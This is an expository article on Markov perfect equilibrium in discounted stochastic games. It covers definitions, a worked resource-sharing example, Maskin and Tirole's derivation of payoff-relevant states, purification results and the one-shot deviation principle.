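# Markov perfect equilibrium in discounted stochastic games: existence, one-shot deviations and the analysis of mechanisms

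## What is a Markov perfect equilibrium?

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies to games played over many periods in which conditions change, such as the size of a fish stock or a firm's capacity. The conditions that matter at a given moment form the *state*. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's choice depends only on the current state, regardless of how the game reached it, and starting from any state, each player's plan is a best response to the others' plans.

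The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), before the concept of Markov perfect equilibrium existed. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call his model the first general one for dynamic games. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, it covered only games with two players whose interests are exactly opposed, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance at every step that the game ends. Shapley proved that both players in such games have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, a result that Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the existence of a stationary equilibrium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, credit Fink with extending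 the result to many players whose interests need not be opposed.

The term "Markov perfect equilibrium" came from economics. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole circulated *A theory of dynamic oligopoly, I*, a study of markets with only a few sellers, as an MIT working paper in 1982. The term was in print by 1987, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, which appeared before the first two parts. In the published version of part I (Maskin and Tirole, 1988), two firms take turns choosing a price or a quantity, and each keeps its choice for two periods. A firm's move depends only on its rival's most recent move. Maskin and Tirole contrasted this with the older theory of repeated games, where a price cut is typically a punishment that one firm has threatened in order to keep the other in line. In their model, a firm that answers a price cut with its own is trying to win back customers.

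### The ingredients of a stochastic game

In the formulation of He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, a discounted stochastic game consists of:

- a finite set of players, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$;
- a set of states, with $s$ for a typical state;
- for each player and each state, a set of feasible actions $A_i(s)$;
- for each player, a payoff $u_i(s,a)$ for the period, which depends on the state and on the *action profile* $a$, the list of everybody's actions;
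- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the current state is $s$ and the players choose $a$;
- for each player, a discount factor $\delta_i$, at least 0 and less than 1.

At the start of each period, all players know the state $s$. They simultaneously choose actions $a$, receive their payoffs and see what the others did. A random draw with probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ then determines the next state. The draw depends on the past only through the current state and actions.

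Several familiar models are special cases. With a single state, the players face the same one-period game repeatedly, so the model is a repeated game. With a single player, it is a Markov decision process, the standard description of one decision maker in a changing environment. With a single state and a discount factor of zero, it reduces to an ordinary one-period game, as Deng and colleagues point out. Games in which players take turns also fit, because a player who is waiting has only one feasible action.

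For example, in the *resource game*, two players share a resource that is either Full or Depleted. When the resource is Full, each player either conserves, for a payoff of 2, or extracts, for a payoff of 3. The resource stays Full only if both conserve. When it is Depleted, both players get 0 and have nothing to decide, and the resource recovers with probability 1/2.

| State | Actions | Payoffs this period | Next state |
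|---|---|---|---|
| Full | both conserve | 2 each | Full |
| Full | one conserves, one extracts | 2 for the conserver, 3 for the extractor | Depleted |
| Full | both extract | 3 each | Depleted |
| Depleted | no choice | 0 each | Full or Depleted, probability 1/2 each |

A player's payoff today depends only on that player's own action. Extraction harms the other player only through the state, and the harm lasts because a Depleted resource stays Depleted for two periods on average. If the game lasted one period, both would extract and neither would harm the other. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023) studies a similar game, in which two players move between a more and a less profitable prisoner's dilemma. In one version, they face the more profitable one next only if both have just cooperated. Unlike the example here, that model has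 no discounting and gives players a choice in both states.

### Discounted payoffs

A player who starts in state $s_1$ evaluates the whole stream of payoffs by the expected discounted sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta_i^{\,t-1}\, u_i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 counts as 2 now, 1.8 next period and about 0.70 ten periods from now. The sum is finite even though the game never ends, because if no payoff exceeds $C$ in absolute value, no total can exceed $C/(1-\delta_i)$.

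The discount factor δ has two common interpretations. In the financial one, Maskin and Tirole's firms face an interest rate $r$ and each period has length $T$, so $\delta = e^{-rT}$, which is closer to 1 when periods are shorter. The other, which Attia and Oliu-Barton trace to Shapley, treats $1 - \delta$ as the probability that the game stops after any given period. Players then receive a payoff in period $t$ only if the game lasts that long, which has probability $\delta^{t-1}$. Under this interpretation, $\delta = 0.9$ describes players who do not mind waiting but expect the game to last ten periods.

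In He and Sun's model, players can have different discount factors. Maskin and Tirole's two firms have the same discount factor, as do the players of the resource game, where δ = 0.9.

### Histories and strategies

The history in period $t$ is the record $h_t = (s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t)$ of all states and actions so far, including the current state. A strategy specifies a feasible choice for every history that could arise. A *pure* strategy assigns a definite action to each history.

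Players may also randomise. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, distinguishes two ways of doing so. With a mixed strategy, a player draws one pure strategy at random before play begins and sticks to it. With a behavioural strategy, the player randomises afresh at each history. Because every player remembers their own past moves and observations, a theorem by Harold Kuhn implies that any strategy of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that produces the same probabilities over plays, whatever the opponents do. We can therefore think of a player as choosing, at each history, a probability for each action.

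A *Markov strategy* depends on the history only through the current state and possibly the date. A *stationary strategy* is a Markov strategy that does not depend on the date. Some authors use "Markov" to mean "stationary". Here the state is part of the game's description. In games described without a state, it must be derived from the payoffs and feasible actions.

Restricting players to Markov strategies greatly reduces the number of strategies available. Suppose the resource game starts in Full. Over the first five periods, 44 histories end in Full, and a player needs a decision for each, so there are $2^{44}$ pure strategies, or more than 17 trillion. A Markov strategy needs only one decision per period, so there are 32 pure Markov strategies. Only two of these are stationary, since the player must either always conserve in Full or always extract.

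Many of the strategies that the restriction excludes are of interest. One example is the plan "conserve until somebody extracts, and from then on always extract". If somebody extracts early and the resource then recovers, the state is Full again, as it was at the start, but the player now extracts instead of conserving. The action depends on whether anyone has extracted before, and not only on the state and the date, so the plan is not Markov.

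### Continuation values

A player's *continuation value* at a state is the player's expected discounted payoff from that state onward when everyone follows given strategies. Stationary strategies make these values easy to compute. If all players use them, the state follows a Markov chain, which Neyman defines as a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The probabilities of future events are then the same every time the chain returns to a state, so each player has only one continuation value per state.

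Write $\sigma$ for a profile of stationary strategies and $\sigma(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the players choose $a$ in state $s$. The values satisfy

$$V_i^{\sigma}(s) = \sum_a \sigma(a \mid s)\left[\,u_i(s,a) + \delta_i \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\sigma}(s')\right].$$

The value today is today's expected payoff plus the discounted expected value of tomorrow's state. This *recursive equation*, also called the Bellman equation, replaces an infinite sum with one linear equation per state.

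In the resource game both players have the same values whenever they behave alike, so the player's index can go. The equation for Depleted does not depend on what the players do in Full, since they have no choice in Depleted:

$$V(D) = 0 + 0.9\left[\tfrac12 V(F) + \tfrac12 V(D)\right], \quad\text{so}\quad V(D) = \tfrac{9}{11}\,V(F).$$

Suppose first that both players always conserve. Full is then followed by Full, and

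$$V(F) = 2 + 0.9\,V(F), \quad\text{so}\quad V(F) = 20, \quad V(D) \approx 16.36.$$

If both always extract, Full is followed by Depleted, and

$$V(F) = 3 + 0.9\,V(D) = 3 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{9}{11}\,V(F), \quad\text{so}\quad V(F) \approx 11.38, \quad V(D) \approx 9.31.$$

The same method works for any finite number of states. If $r$ is the vector of expected payoffs and $Q$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the given strategies, then the vector of values $V$ satisfies $V = r + \delta Q V$. This gives $V = (I - \delta Q)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that the inverse always exists, so a profile of stationary strategies has exactly one set of values.

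Their formulas and Sorin's include an extra factor of 1 − δ, which turns a total into a weighted average per period. On that scale, the values starting from Full are 2 for conservation and about 1.14 for extraction. In the long run, two extractors find the resource Full in only one period out of three and earn 1 per period on average. Their value from Full is slightly higher because they start there and early periods weigh more.

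We need the value at Depleted, 16.36, even though players who start in Full and always conserve never reach that state. It is what a player would face after departing from the plan, and to judge whether conserving is worthwhile we have to compare staying in Full with ending up in Depleted. We make this comparison in the *auxiliary game*, the one-period game at a state in which each player's payoff is today's payoff plus the discounted continuation value. Once the values are known, a single number for each possible next state summarises the whole infinite future.

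### From Nash equilibrium to Markov perfect equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. This is a weak condition in dynamic games because it compares payoffs only from the start of the game. Suppose an established firm plans to flood the market at a ruinous loss if a competitor enters, so the competitor stays out. The firm never has to carry out the plan, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the competitor did enter, the firm would not want to carry out the plan.

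Subgame perfection removes such empty threats. The part of the game that follows a given history is a *subgame*, and a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a strategy profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that follow histories that should never occur if everyone follows the profile.

A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, give this definition for a broad class of games in which players observe all past actions. When the strategies are also stationary, the condition takes a simple form, because all histories that end in the same state lead to the same subgame. A stationary profile $\sigma$ is a Markov perfect equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$,

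$$V_i^{\sigma}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\tau_i,\, \sigma_{-i})}(s),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of the other players, which stay as they were.

Deng and colleagues compare $\sigma$ only with other stationary strategies, whereas subgame perfection also allows alternatives that use the entire history. The difference doesn't matter for finite games with discounting. If everyone else responds only to the state, a single player faces a Markov decision process, where no strategy does better than the best stationary one. Maskin and Tirole proved the corresponding result for their duopoly in 1988. If a firm's rival responds only to the payoff-relevant history, the firm can do just as well by doing the same. So no player can gain by deviating from a Markov perfect equilibrium, even to a strategy that uses the entire history.

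The Markov condition rules out many other equilibria, which is a large part of its appeal in applied work. Maskin and Tirole (2001) list the practical advantages: there are often far fewer equilibria to deal with, a statistical model of the game has fewer parameters to estimate, and Markov models are easy to simulate.

The restriction to Markov strategies leaves fewer equilibria, but it can leave more than one. In the resource game with δ = 0.9, "both always conserve" and "both always extract" will both turn out to be Markov perfect equilibria. Starting from Full, the first is worth 20 to each player and the second 11.38. In their oligopoly models, Maskin and Tirole found a unique symmetric equilibrium when firms compete in quantities and have large fixed costs, but several equilibria when firms compete in prices (*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*). In some of these the price is steady,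 and in others the firms undercut each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a higher price.

Always extracting can be an equilibrium even though each player would get 20 instead of 11.38 if both conserved. Equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed, and a player who conserves alone cannot keep the resource Full.

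## Which parts of the past may a strategy depend on?

The resource game came with its state already defined, but many games do not. When a modeller supplies the state, that choice determines how much the Markov restriction excludes. Suppose we split Full into two states, "Full, and nobody has ever extracted" and "Full, and somebody has". Payoffs and feasible actions stay the same, but the plan "conserve until somebody extracts, and always extract afterwards" now depends only on the state, so it is Markov. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses this freedom to recast a repeated game as a stochastic game whose states are the records of the last $L$ periods. Equilibria in which players respond to those records are then exactly the stationary equilibria of the new game.

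Maskin and Tirole noted in 2001 that researchers had mostly decided case by case what belongs in the state. They proposed deriving the state from the payoffs and feasible actions instead, so that the modeller has no discretion over it.

### Deriving the state

Their method applies to games in which everyone sees all past actions. Player $i$ receives a payoff $u_i(h,f)$ from each complete play, which consists of a history $h$ up to now and a future $f$. Chance moves count as the actions of an artificial player, "nature". A *partition* sorts the histories at a given date into cells, with each history in exactly one cell. A strategy *respects* the partition if it prescribes the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, after all histories in a cell.

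Suppose for now that all players use the same partition. It is *consistent* if any two histories in the same cell meet two conditions:

- every player has the same feasible actions after both, now and at every later point;
- as long as the other players' strategies respect the partition, each player ranks their own continuation strategies in the same way after both.

Ranking strategies "in the same way" after two histories means that a player's expected payoffs after one history equal a positive number times those after the other, plus a constant.

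The second condition is the important one. If your opponent in the resource game punishes past extraction, you need to know whether anyone has extracted. Your opponent may need to know only because you respond to past extraction too. Maskin and Tirole call it "bootstrapping" when each player conditions on a variable only because the others do. Under their definition, an event matters only if some player would need to know about it even when nobody else responded to it.

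The partition that gives every history its own cell is always consistent, because it groups nothing together. We want the coarsest consistent partition, which draws the fewest distinctions, but it isn't obvious that there is only one. For example, players might be able to ignore past prices as long as they all take account of past quantities, or ignore quantities as long as they all take account of prices.

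If players can forget either of two distinctions, they can forget both. Suppose one consistent partition puts histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same cell and another does the same for $h'$ and $h''$. Merging the two partitions puts all three histories in one cell. Players who respect the merged partition also respect both originals, because they draw fewer distinctions than either allows. If everyone else does this, the remaining player ranks plans the same way after $h$ and $h'$, because the first partition is consistent, and the same way after $h'$ and $h''$, because the second is. The ranking is therefore the same after all three histories, so the merged partition is also consistent. Merging all consistent partitions gives a single coarsest one. The argument works because each player needs to remember less when the others remember less.

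Maskin and Tirole define the state, or payoff-relevant history, as a cell of this coarsest partition. A Markov strategy is one that respects it.

The merging step needs more care when there are infinitely many histories. Maskin and Tirole's uniqueness proof combines finitely many partitions, which is enough when players have finitely many actions and strategies may depend on the date. It does not cover firms that can set any price, or stationary strategies, for which histories of different lengths can share a cell. Greinecker's *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces* (2009) covers both cases using a 1942 theorem by Ore about partitions of arbitrary sets. By that theorem, however many partitions we merge, two elements end up in the same cell only if a finite chain connects them, with each neighbouring pair already sharing a cell in one of the original partitions.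 The step from $h$ to $h'$ to $h''$ is such a chain, so the argument can proceed one link at a time. The states therefore exist and are unique for any action sets, whether or not strategies may depend on the date. Greinecker's method does not extend to continuous-time differential games, because strategies in those games may not determine a course of play.

### When players need different memories

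Different players may partition the same histories differently. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and players 2 and 3 then move simultaneously. Player 2 faces the same decision after A and B but a different one after C, while player 3 faces the same decision after B and C but a different one after A. Each can ignore a distinction that the other needs, because neither player's action affects what the other prefers.

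A *nondegeneracy condition* excludes such cases. It requires that whenever two players move at the same time, each can affect how the other ranks actions. Under this condition, if player 2 distinguished two histories, player 2 could act differently after them, so player 3 would have to distinguish them as well. The resource game meets the condition because a player does best to extract if the other extracts, since the resource will become Depleted anyway, but may prefer to conserve if the other conserves.

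Maskin and Tirole add a similar condition on consecutive moves, which requires that whoever moves next period can affect how today's player ranks actions. It ensures that two histories in the same cell still share a cell after the same actions follow both, so players never have to recover a distinction they have already dropped. If the condition on simultaneous moves fails, a unique coarsest solution still exists, but it consists of a separate partition for each player.

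### A practical test

Finding the coarsest partition directly is cumbersome, so Maskin and Tirole provide a shortcut. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ at the same date that leave everyone with the same feasible actions. They pass the test if, for each player $i$, there are a number $\alpha_i > 0$ and a function $\beta_i$ such that

$$u_i(h', f) = \alpha_i\, u_i(h, f) + \beta_i(a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every future } f,$$

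where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions in the current period.

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. Neither does adding an amount that depends only on what the others do in the current period, because they choose at the same time as the player and cannot react. In one example, a player can get 0 or 1 after $h$, and 8, 6, −3 or −1 after $h'$. The player has the same decision to make after both histories, because doubling 0 and 1 and then adding 6 or −3, depending on the other player's action, produces all four payoffs after $h'$.

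The added term must not depend on the others' *future* actions, because those can respond to what the player does now. Suppose player 1 chooses T or B today, and tomorrow player 2 will answer T with L and B with R. Suppose also that player 1's payoffs after $h'$ are the same as after $h$, except that player 1 loses 2 if player 2 plays L and gains 1 if player 2 plays R. This adjustment depends only on player 2's action, but it makes T less attractive to player 1 and B more attractive. In Maskin and Tirole's example, it reverses player 1's choice.

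Under the nondegeneracy condition for simultaneous moves, two histories that pass the test belong to the same state. To show the converse, that two histories in the same state pass the test, Maskin and Tirole need two more assumptions. Each player must be able to affect how the players who move next rank their actions, and each must have some way of playing that yields the same total payoff after either history.

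To apply the test to the resource game, with δ = 0.9, take two histories that end in Full at the start of period 4. In history A, both players have conserved three times, so each has earned 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. In history B, both extracted in period 1, the resource was Depleted in period 2 and then recovered, and both conserved in period 3. Each has earned 3 + 0 + 1.62 = 4.62. From period 4 onward, the same choices lead to the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so for every future $f$

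$$u_i(B, f) = u_i(A, f) - 0.80.$$

The test holds with $\alpha_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = -0.80$, and A and B belong to the same state. A player who conserves after A but extracts after B is therefore not using a Markov strategy.

For stationary strategies, we also have to compare different dates. A future that starts from Full in period 4 offers the same payoffs as one that starts from Full in period 1, except that discounting multiplies them by $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and payoffs from earlier periods add a constant. Players therefore rank their plans the same way at both dates. Players have different feasible actions after histories that end in Depleted, so those histories need a separate cell. The derived states are Full and Depleted, and there is no need to split Full according to past extraction.

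Other rules could make past extraction relevant. If every extraction after a player's first reduced that player's payoff by an extra 2, a player who had extracted before would get 1 today from extracting and 2 from conserving. Past extraction would then affect the choice, and the state would have to include it. A fixed fine for past extraction, payable in period 4 whatever the player does then, would only change $\beta_i$, so the state would not have to include past extraction.

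### The case for Markov strategies

The derivation shows that players can disregard the rest of the past if everyone else does, but not that they will. Besides the practical advantages, Maskin and Tirole give three arguments for expecting, or at least studying, such behaviour: it is simple, it treats bygones as bygones, and it fits the principle that minor causes should have minor effects.

Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality, in the sense that if everyone else used a coarser partition of histories, some player would sometimes want to distinguish between histories that it groups together. They are also the least complex by a common measure, the number of internal states a machine would need to carry out the strategy.

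However, Rubinstein (1991) pointed out in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that a simple plan can require odd beliefs. Suppose two people bargain over a surplus, and player 1's strategy is to demand 50% in every period and reject anything less, whatever has happened before. But player 1 demands 60% in each of the first 17 periods. According to the strategy, player 2 should still expect a demand of 50% in period 18. If player 2 believes that player 1 sticks to simple plans, expecting 60% again would be more natural. Assuming a stationary strategy therefore means that player 2's expectations don't respond to player 1's past demands. Rubinstein thought this eliminated much of what sequential games are supposed to model, namely how people change their behaviour and beliefs with experience.

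Maskin and Tirole sympathise with this view but don't regard it as a criticism of Markov strategies. They read the example as a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences. For such games they recommend a different concept, Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players update their beliefs about each other's type from what they observe. This answers Rubinstein if the modeller is willing to add the uncertainty. It offers less support for bargaining models with complete information and stationary strategies, because player 2 then has nothing to learn from the 17 demands. Part of the problem arises in all subgame-perfect equilibria, Markov or not, because players expect a deviator to follow the equilibrium strategy from then on. The Markov restriction also prevents the strategy itself from depending on the 17 demands.

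The argument from bygones is that players should behave in the same way after any two histories that leave them with the same feasible actions and the same preferences. Maskin and Tirole cite Harsanyi and Selten, who considered a closely related principle indispensable for any theory that selects among equilibria on strategic grounds alone.

Under this principle, Markov players in a repeated game with a single state cannot reward or punish anything, because all histories leave the same subgame. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives an example in which this restriction changes the outcome. Alice chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 1 gives her a payoff of 1 and Bob a payoff of −1, while choosing 0 gives both of them 0. Bob sees her choice and then adds 1 to her payoff or subtracts 1 from it, which does not affect his own. If Bob's choice does not depend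 on Alice's, she chooses 1 and he ends up with −1. If he rewards 0 and punishes 1, she chooses 0 and he ends up with 0. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because Bob is indifferent and so is willing to carry out the punishment. But the equilibrium isn't Markov, because Bob's action depends on Alice's choice even though his decision problem is the same whatever she did.

The example shows the difference between two standards for discarding information. Tang and colleagues call the information that players retain *mutually sufficient* if each player needs nothing more as long as the others also use only what they retain. This resembles Maskin and Tirole's consistency condition, extended to games with private information. In finite games, mutual sufficiency guarantees that an equilibrium exists in strategies that use only the retained information, but some of the original equilibrium payoffs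 may be lost. Information is *unilaterally sufficient* if a player needs nothing more whatever the others do, and restricting everyone to such information preserves all the equilibrium payoffs. If Bob ignores Alice's choice, the information he retains meets only the mutual standard. The derivation of the Markov state also relies on a mutual standard, so it does not guarantee that restricting players to that state preserves all the equilibrium payoffs.

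Markov strategies can still support something like punishment when a past action remains in force. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, consider a prisoner's dilemma with two cooperative actions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a defection, $d$. The players take turns, and each action stays in place until that player's next turn, so the opponent's latest action is part of the state. For δ between 1/2 and 20/31, there is a Markov perfect equilibrium in which each player copies that action. Cooperation then continues indefinitely, and a player who defects faces defection from then on. However, no Markov perfect equilibrium has player 1 always playing $c_1$ and player 2 always playing $c_2$, although sufficiently patient players can sustain this pattern by threatening permanent defection.

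### Small changes in payoffs

The principle that minor causes should have minor effects seems to favour Markov strategies, since an event that does not affect payoffs or feasible actions should not affect behaviour. But the principle also counts against them, because two histories belong to the same state only if certain payoffs are exactly equal, and a tiny change can break that equality. If every player always has at least three actions, then in almost every game with a given sequence of moves, each history is a separate state, so the Markov restriction excludes no strategies.

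Maskin and Tirole respond that we should also apply the principle to the perturbed game. An event that had no effect on payoffs in the original game has only a small effect on them after a small perturbation, so it should have only a small effect on behaviour. We should therefore look for equilibria of the perturbed game that are close to the Markov perfect equilibria of the original. This works only if such equilibria exist, and sometimes they do not.

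Their counterexample has two moves. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 observes this and chooses L or R. The following payoffs, with player 1's listed first, produce the same problem:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 answers L | Player 2 answers R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, ε | 0, 0 |
| D | 3/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 + ε |

If ε is positive, however small, player 2 strictly prefers L after U and R after D. Player 1 then gets 1 from U and 1/2 from D, so player 1 chooses U. These strategies form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 and ε.

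If ε is zero, player 2 is indifferent between L and R after either choice. The two histories then belong to the same state, so a Markov strategy must assign the same probabilities to L and R after both. Whatever those probabilities are, player 1 gets 1/2 more from D than from U, so player 1 chooses D and player 2 gets 1. As ε shrinks to zero, the equilibrium payoffs approach 1 and 0, but no Markov perfect equilibrium of the limiting game has payoffs near those.

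The counterexample depends on player 2's exact indifference in the limiting game, and Maskin and Tirole prove that in finite-horizon games such failures are exceptional. With the order of moves, the feasible actions and the states held fixed, for almost all payoffs that give rise to those states, the game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria. All of them are *robust*, meaning that any game with sufficiently similar payoffs has a Markov perfect equilibrium close by. "Almost all" means an open and dense set of payoffs. The similar game need not have the same states, so the theorem covers perturbations that make every past action relevant.

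The theorem does not cover games with an infinite horizon, including the resource game. It also does not eliminate other equilibria of the perturbed game, in which players may respond strongly to events that barely affect payoffs. Maskin and Tirole reject those equilibria because of the principle about minor causes. Someone who doubts the principle could reasonably keep them.

### A foundation based on limited memory

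In *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) show that in one class of games, non-Markov equilibria disappear once players have small private reasons to prefer one action over another.

Their main example is the chain-store game. In each period a new entrant decides whether to enter the market of a long-lived incumbent. If the entrant stays out, both get 1. If the entrant enters, the incumbent either accommodates, which gives the entrant 2 and the incumbent 0, or fights, which gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent $-c$. Each entrant sees only what happened in the previous period, while the incumbent remembers everything.

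The incumbent would like a reputation for fighting. In one equilibrium, no entry occurs, and the incumbent plans to fight any entrant with probability 1/2 regardless of the past. Entrants are then indifferent between entering and staying out. They stay out unless the incumbent accommodated in the previous period, in which case they enter with probability $c/[\delta(1+c)]$.

With $c = 1$ and δ = 0.9, this probability is 5/9. Accommodating saves the incumbent 1 today but raises the chance of entry next period from 0 to 5/9. An entry reduces the incumbent's payoff by 2 in total, so the expected discounted loss is 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1. The incumbent is therefore indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and is willing to fight half the time.

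The entrants' behaviour is peculiar. They expect the same response from the incumbent whatever happened last period, but their probability of entering depends on what happened. They have no reason to do this except that they are indifferent.

Suppose every player receives a small random addition to the payoff from one of the available actions. Only that player observes it, just before moving, and the additions are independent across players and periods. Each player then almost always has a unique best action. The next entrant will not know what happened before the current period, so the consequences of the incumbent's response to entry cannot depend on that earlier history, and neither does the incumbent's best action. The current entrant therefore expects the same response whatever happened last period, so its decision to enter does not depend on last period either. Since accommodation no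 longer attracts more entrants, fighting has no benefit. If the additions are small, the incumbent always accommodates and every entrant enters.

An equilibrium is *purifiable* if some sequence of such perturbations, shrinking to zero, has equilibria that converge to it. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that every purifiable equilibrium is Markov, mainly assuming that only one player moves at a time and that every player, except possibly one, lives for a bounded time and observes only what happens during that time. A player with strict preferences responds to an irrelevant past event only if some later player also responds to it. The same is true of that later player, and so on without end, which is impossible if memories are short.

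The memory assumption is essential. Bhaskar and colleagues (2012) show that the no-entry equilibrium of the chain-store game becomes purifiable if entrants' strategies can depend on the entire past.

Requiring every player to have a strict preference at every history would also eliminate non-Markov equilibria in these games, but it would eliminate Markov equilibria with randomisation too. In Maskin and Tirole's model of price competition, for example, firms can sustain a collusive price with Markov strategies only if they randomise after certain deviations. Purification allows for randomisation because a player with a private payoff addition has a strict preference but appears to randomise to anyone who cannot see the addition. Bhaskar and colleagues also apply a theorem by Doraszelski and Escobar to obtain a partial converse. For almost all payoffs in a stochastic game with finitely many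 states and actions and one mover at a time, every stationary Markov equilibrium is purifiable.

The result no longer holds when the entrant and the incumbent move simultaneously. Suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent fights as long as both did so in the previous period, and otherwise the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. If the incumbent is patient enough, both players have strict incentives at every history, so the equilibrium survives small additions to payoffs, even though it depends on irrelevant history and each entrant remembers only one period. The two players' responses to the past support each other within the same period, so they don't need an endless chain of later players to support them.

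The resource game also has simultaneous moves in Full, and its players remember everything. Suppose both plan to conserve until somebody extracts and to extract from then on. A player who has seen no extraction then gets 20 by conserving and 11.38 by extracting. After an extraction, a player who conserves in Full gives up 1 without saving the resource. Because these incentives are strict, purification gives no reason to exclude the plan.

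Purification can still matter in some games with simultaneous moves. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) applies it to games in which players have records of past conduct. Under certain conditions on payoffs and record-keeping, including that player 2's record reflects only player 2's own behaviour, player 1 chooses a strictly dominant action in every purifiable equilibrium and so never gives up payoff to cooperate.

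What players observe also matters. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a sequence of short-lived players, each of whom can pay 1 to give the previous player 2. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, nobody pays. But if each player sees only the total number of payments by the last two players, and not who paid, there is an equilibrium in which each player pays if and only if that total is 2, and everybody pays. The total includes an older action, so it passes information about the past from one player to the next. After a total of 1, a player who thinks the most recent player did not pay expects the next player to see a total below 2 anyway, and so strictly prefers not to pay. In this example, less precise information lets players sustain cooperation that would be impossible if they saw each action separately.

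The model also excludes communication, which could extend memory beyond a single lifetime. Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that it would do so reliably. For instance, an owner about to sell a firm has an incentive to report whichever history makes the firm look most valuable.

Adding labels to the state affects the two approaches differently. If we include last period's outcome in the chain-store state, the no-entry equilibrium formally becomes Markov, but it does not survive payoff additions unrelated to the label. If the label records whether the incumbent has *ever* accommodated, an equilibrium in which entrants stay out until the first accommodation does survive, because players can now respond to the infinite past. Maskin and Tirole's derivation removes both labels because neither affects payoffs or feasible actions.

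For applied work, Bhaskar and colleagues find the Markov assumption more convincing for investment, entry and exit decisions than for day-to-day competition in prices or quantities. Firms plausibly make the first kind of decision one at a time and where competitors can see them, and successive generations of managers have limited memories. Day-to-day competition is closer to simultaneous play.

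## When is it enough to check one deviation at a time?

To confirm directly that a profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium, we would have to compare each player's strategy with every alternative, from every state. Checking the alternatives one by one is infeasible, since even five periods of the resource game allow trillions of strategies. In discounted games with bounded payoffs, the *one-shot deviation principle* makes this search unnecessary. If no player can gain by departing from their strategy at a single point and then returning to it, no player can gain by any departure, however long or complicated. For a stationary profile in the resource game, this leaves one comparison per player.

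Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the idea to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for a single decision maker. It carries over to games because equilibrium is defined by considering one player at a time, with the other players' strategies held fixed.

### One player's decision problem

Suppose everyone except player $i$ uses a stationary strategy. Player $i$ doesn't know which actions the others will draw, but can average over them. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, writes the averaged payoffs and transition probabilities as

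$$\tilde u_i(s,b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\, u_i(s,b,a_{-i}), \qquad \tilde P(s'\mid s,b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\, P(s'\mid s,b,a_{-i}),$$

where $b$ is player $i$'s own action. Both depend only on the current state and on $b$, so player $i$ faces a Markov decision process. In the resource game, for example, suppose the opponent conserves in Full with probability $q$. Conserving then pays 2 and keeps the resource Full with probability $q$, while extracting pays 3 and depletes it for certain.

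Blackwell's theorem applies to this problem. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* proves it for finitely many states and actions: for every discount factor, the decision maker has a pure stationary strategy that is optimal from every initial state. Intuitively, if an optimal strategy prescribed different behaviour after two histories that end in the same state, the decision maker could use the better of the two continuations after both histories and lose nothing.

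The chapter's proof takes another route, which also provides a way to calculate the best reply. Start with a guess $w(s)$ for the value of each state, and revise it by choosing the best action today as if the guess were correct for tomorrow:

$$(Tw)(s) = \max_{b}\left[\tilde u_i(s,b) + \delta_i \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'\mid s,b)\, w(s')\right].$$

If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the revised guesses differ by at most $\delta_i d$, because tomorrow's values enter with weight $\delta_i$. Repeated revision therefore converges to a single $w$ that further revision leaves unchanged. Suppose the opponent always conserves, δ = 0.9, and we start with a guess of 0 for both states. The first round gives 3 for Full and 0 for Depleted, since extracting is best when future values are set to 0. The second gives 4.7 and 1.35, with conserving now the best action in Full, and the third gives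 6.23 and 2.72. After $n$ rounds the guesses lie within $20 \times 0.9^n$ of their limits, which are 20 for Full and 16.36 for Depleted.

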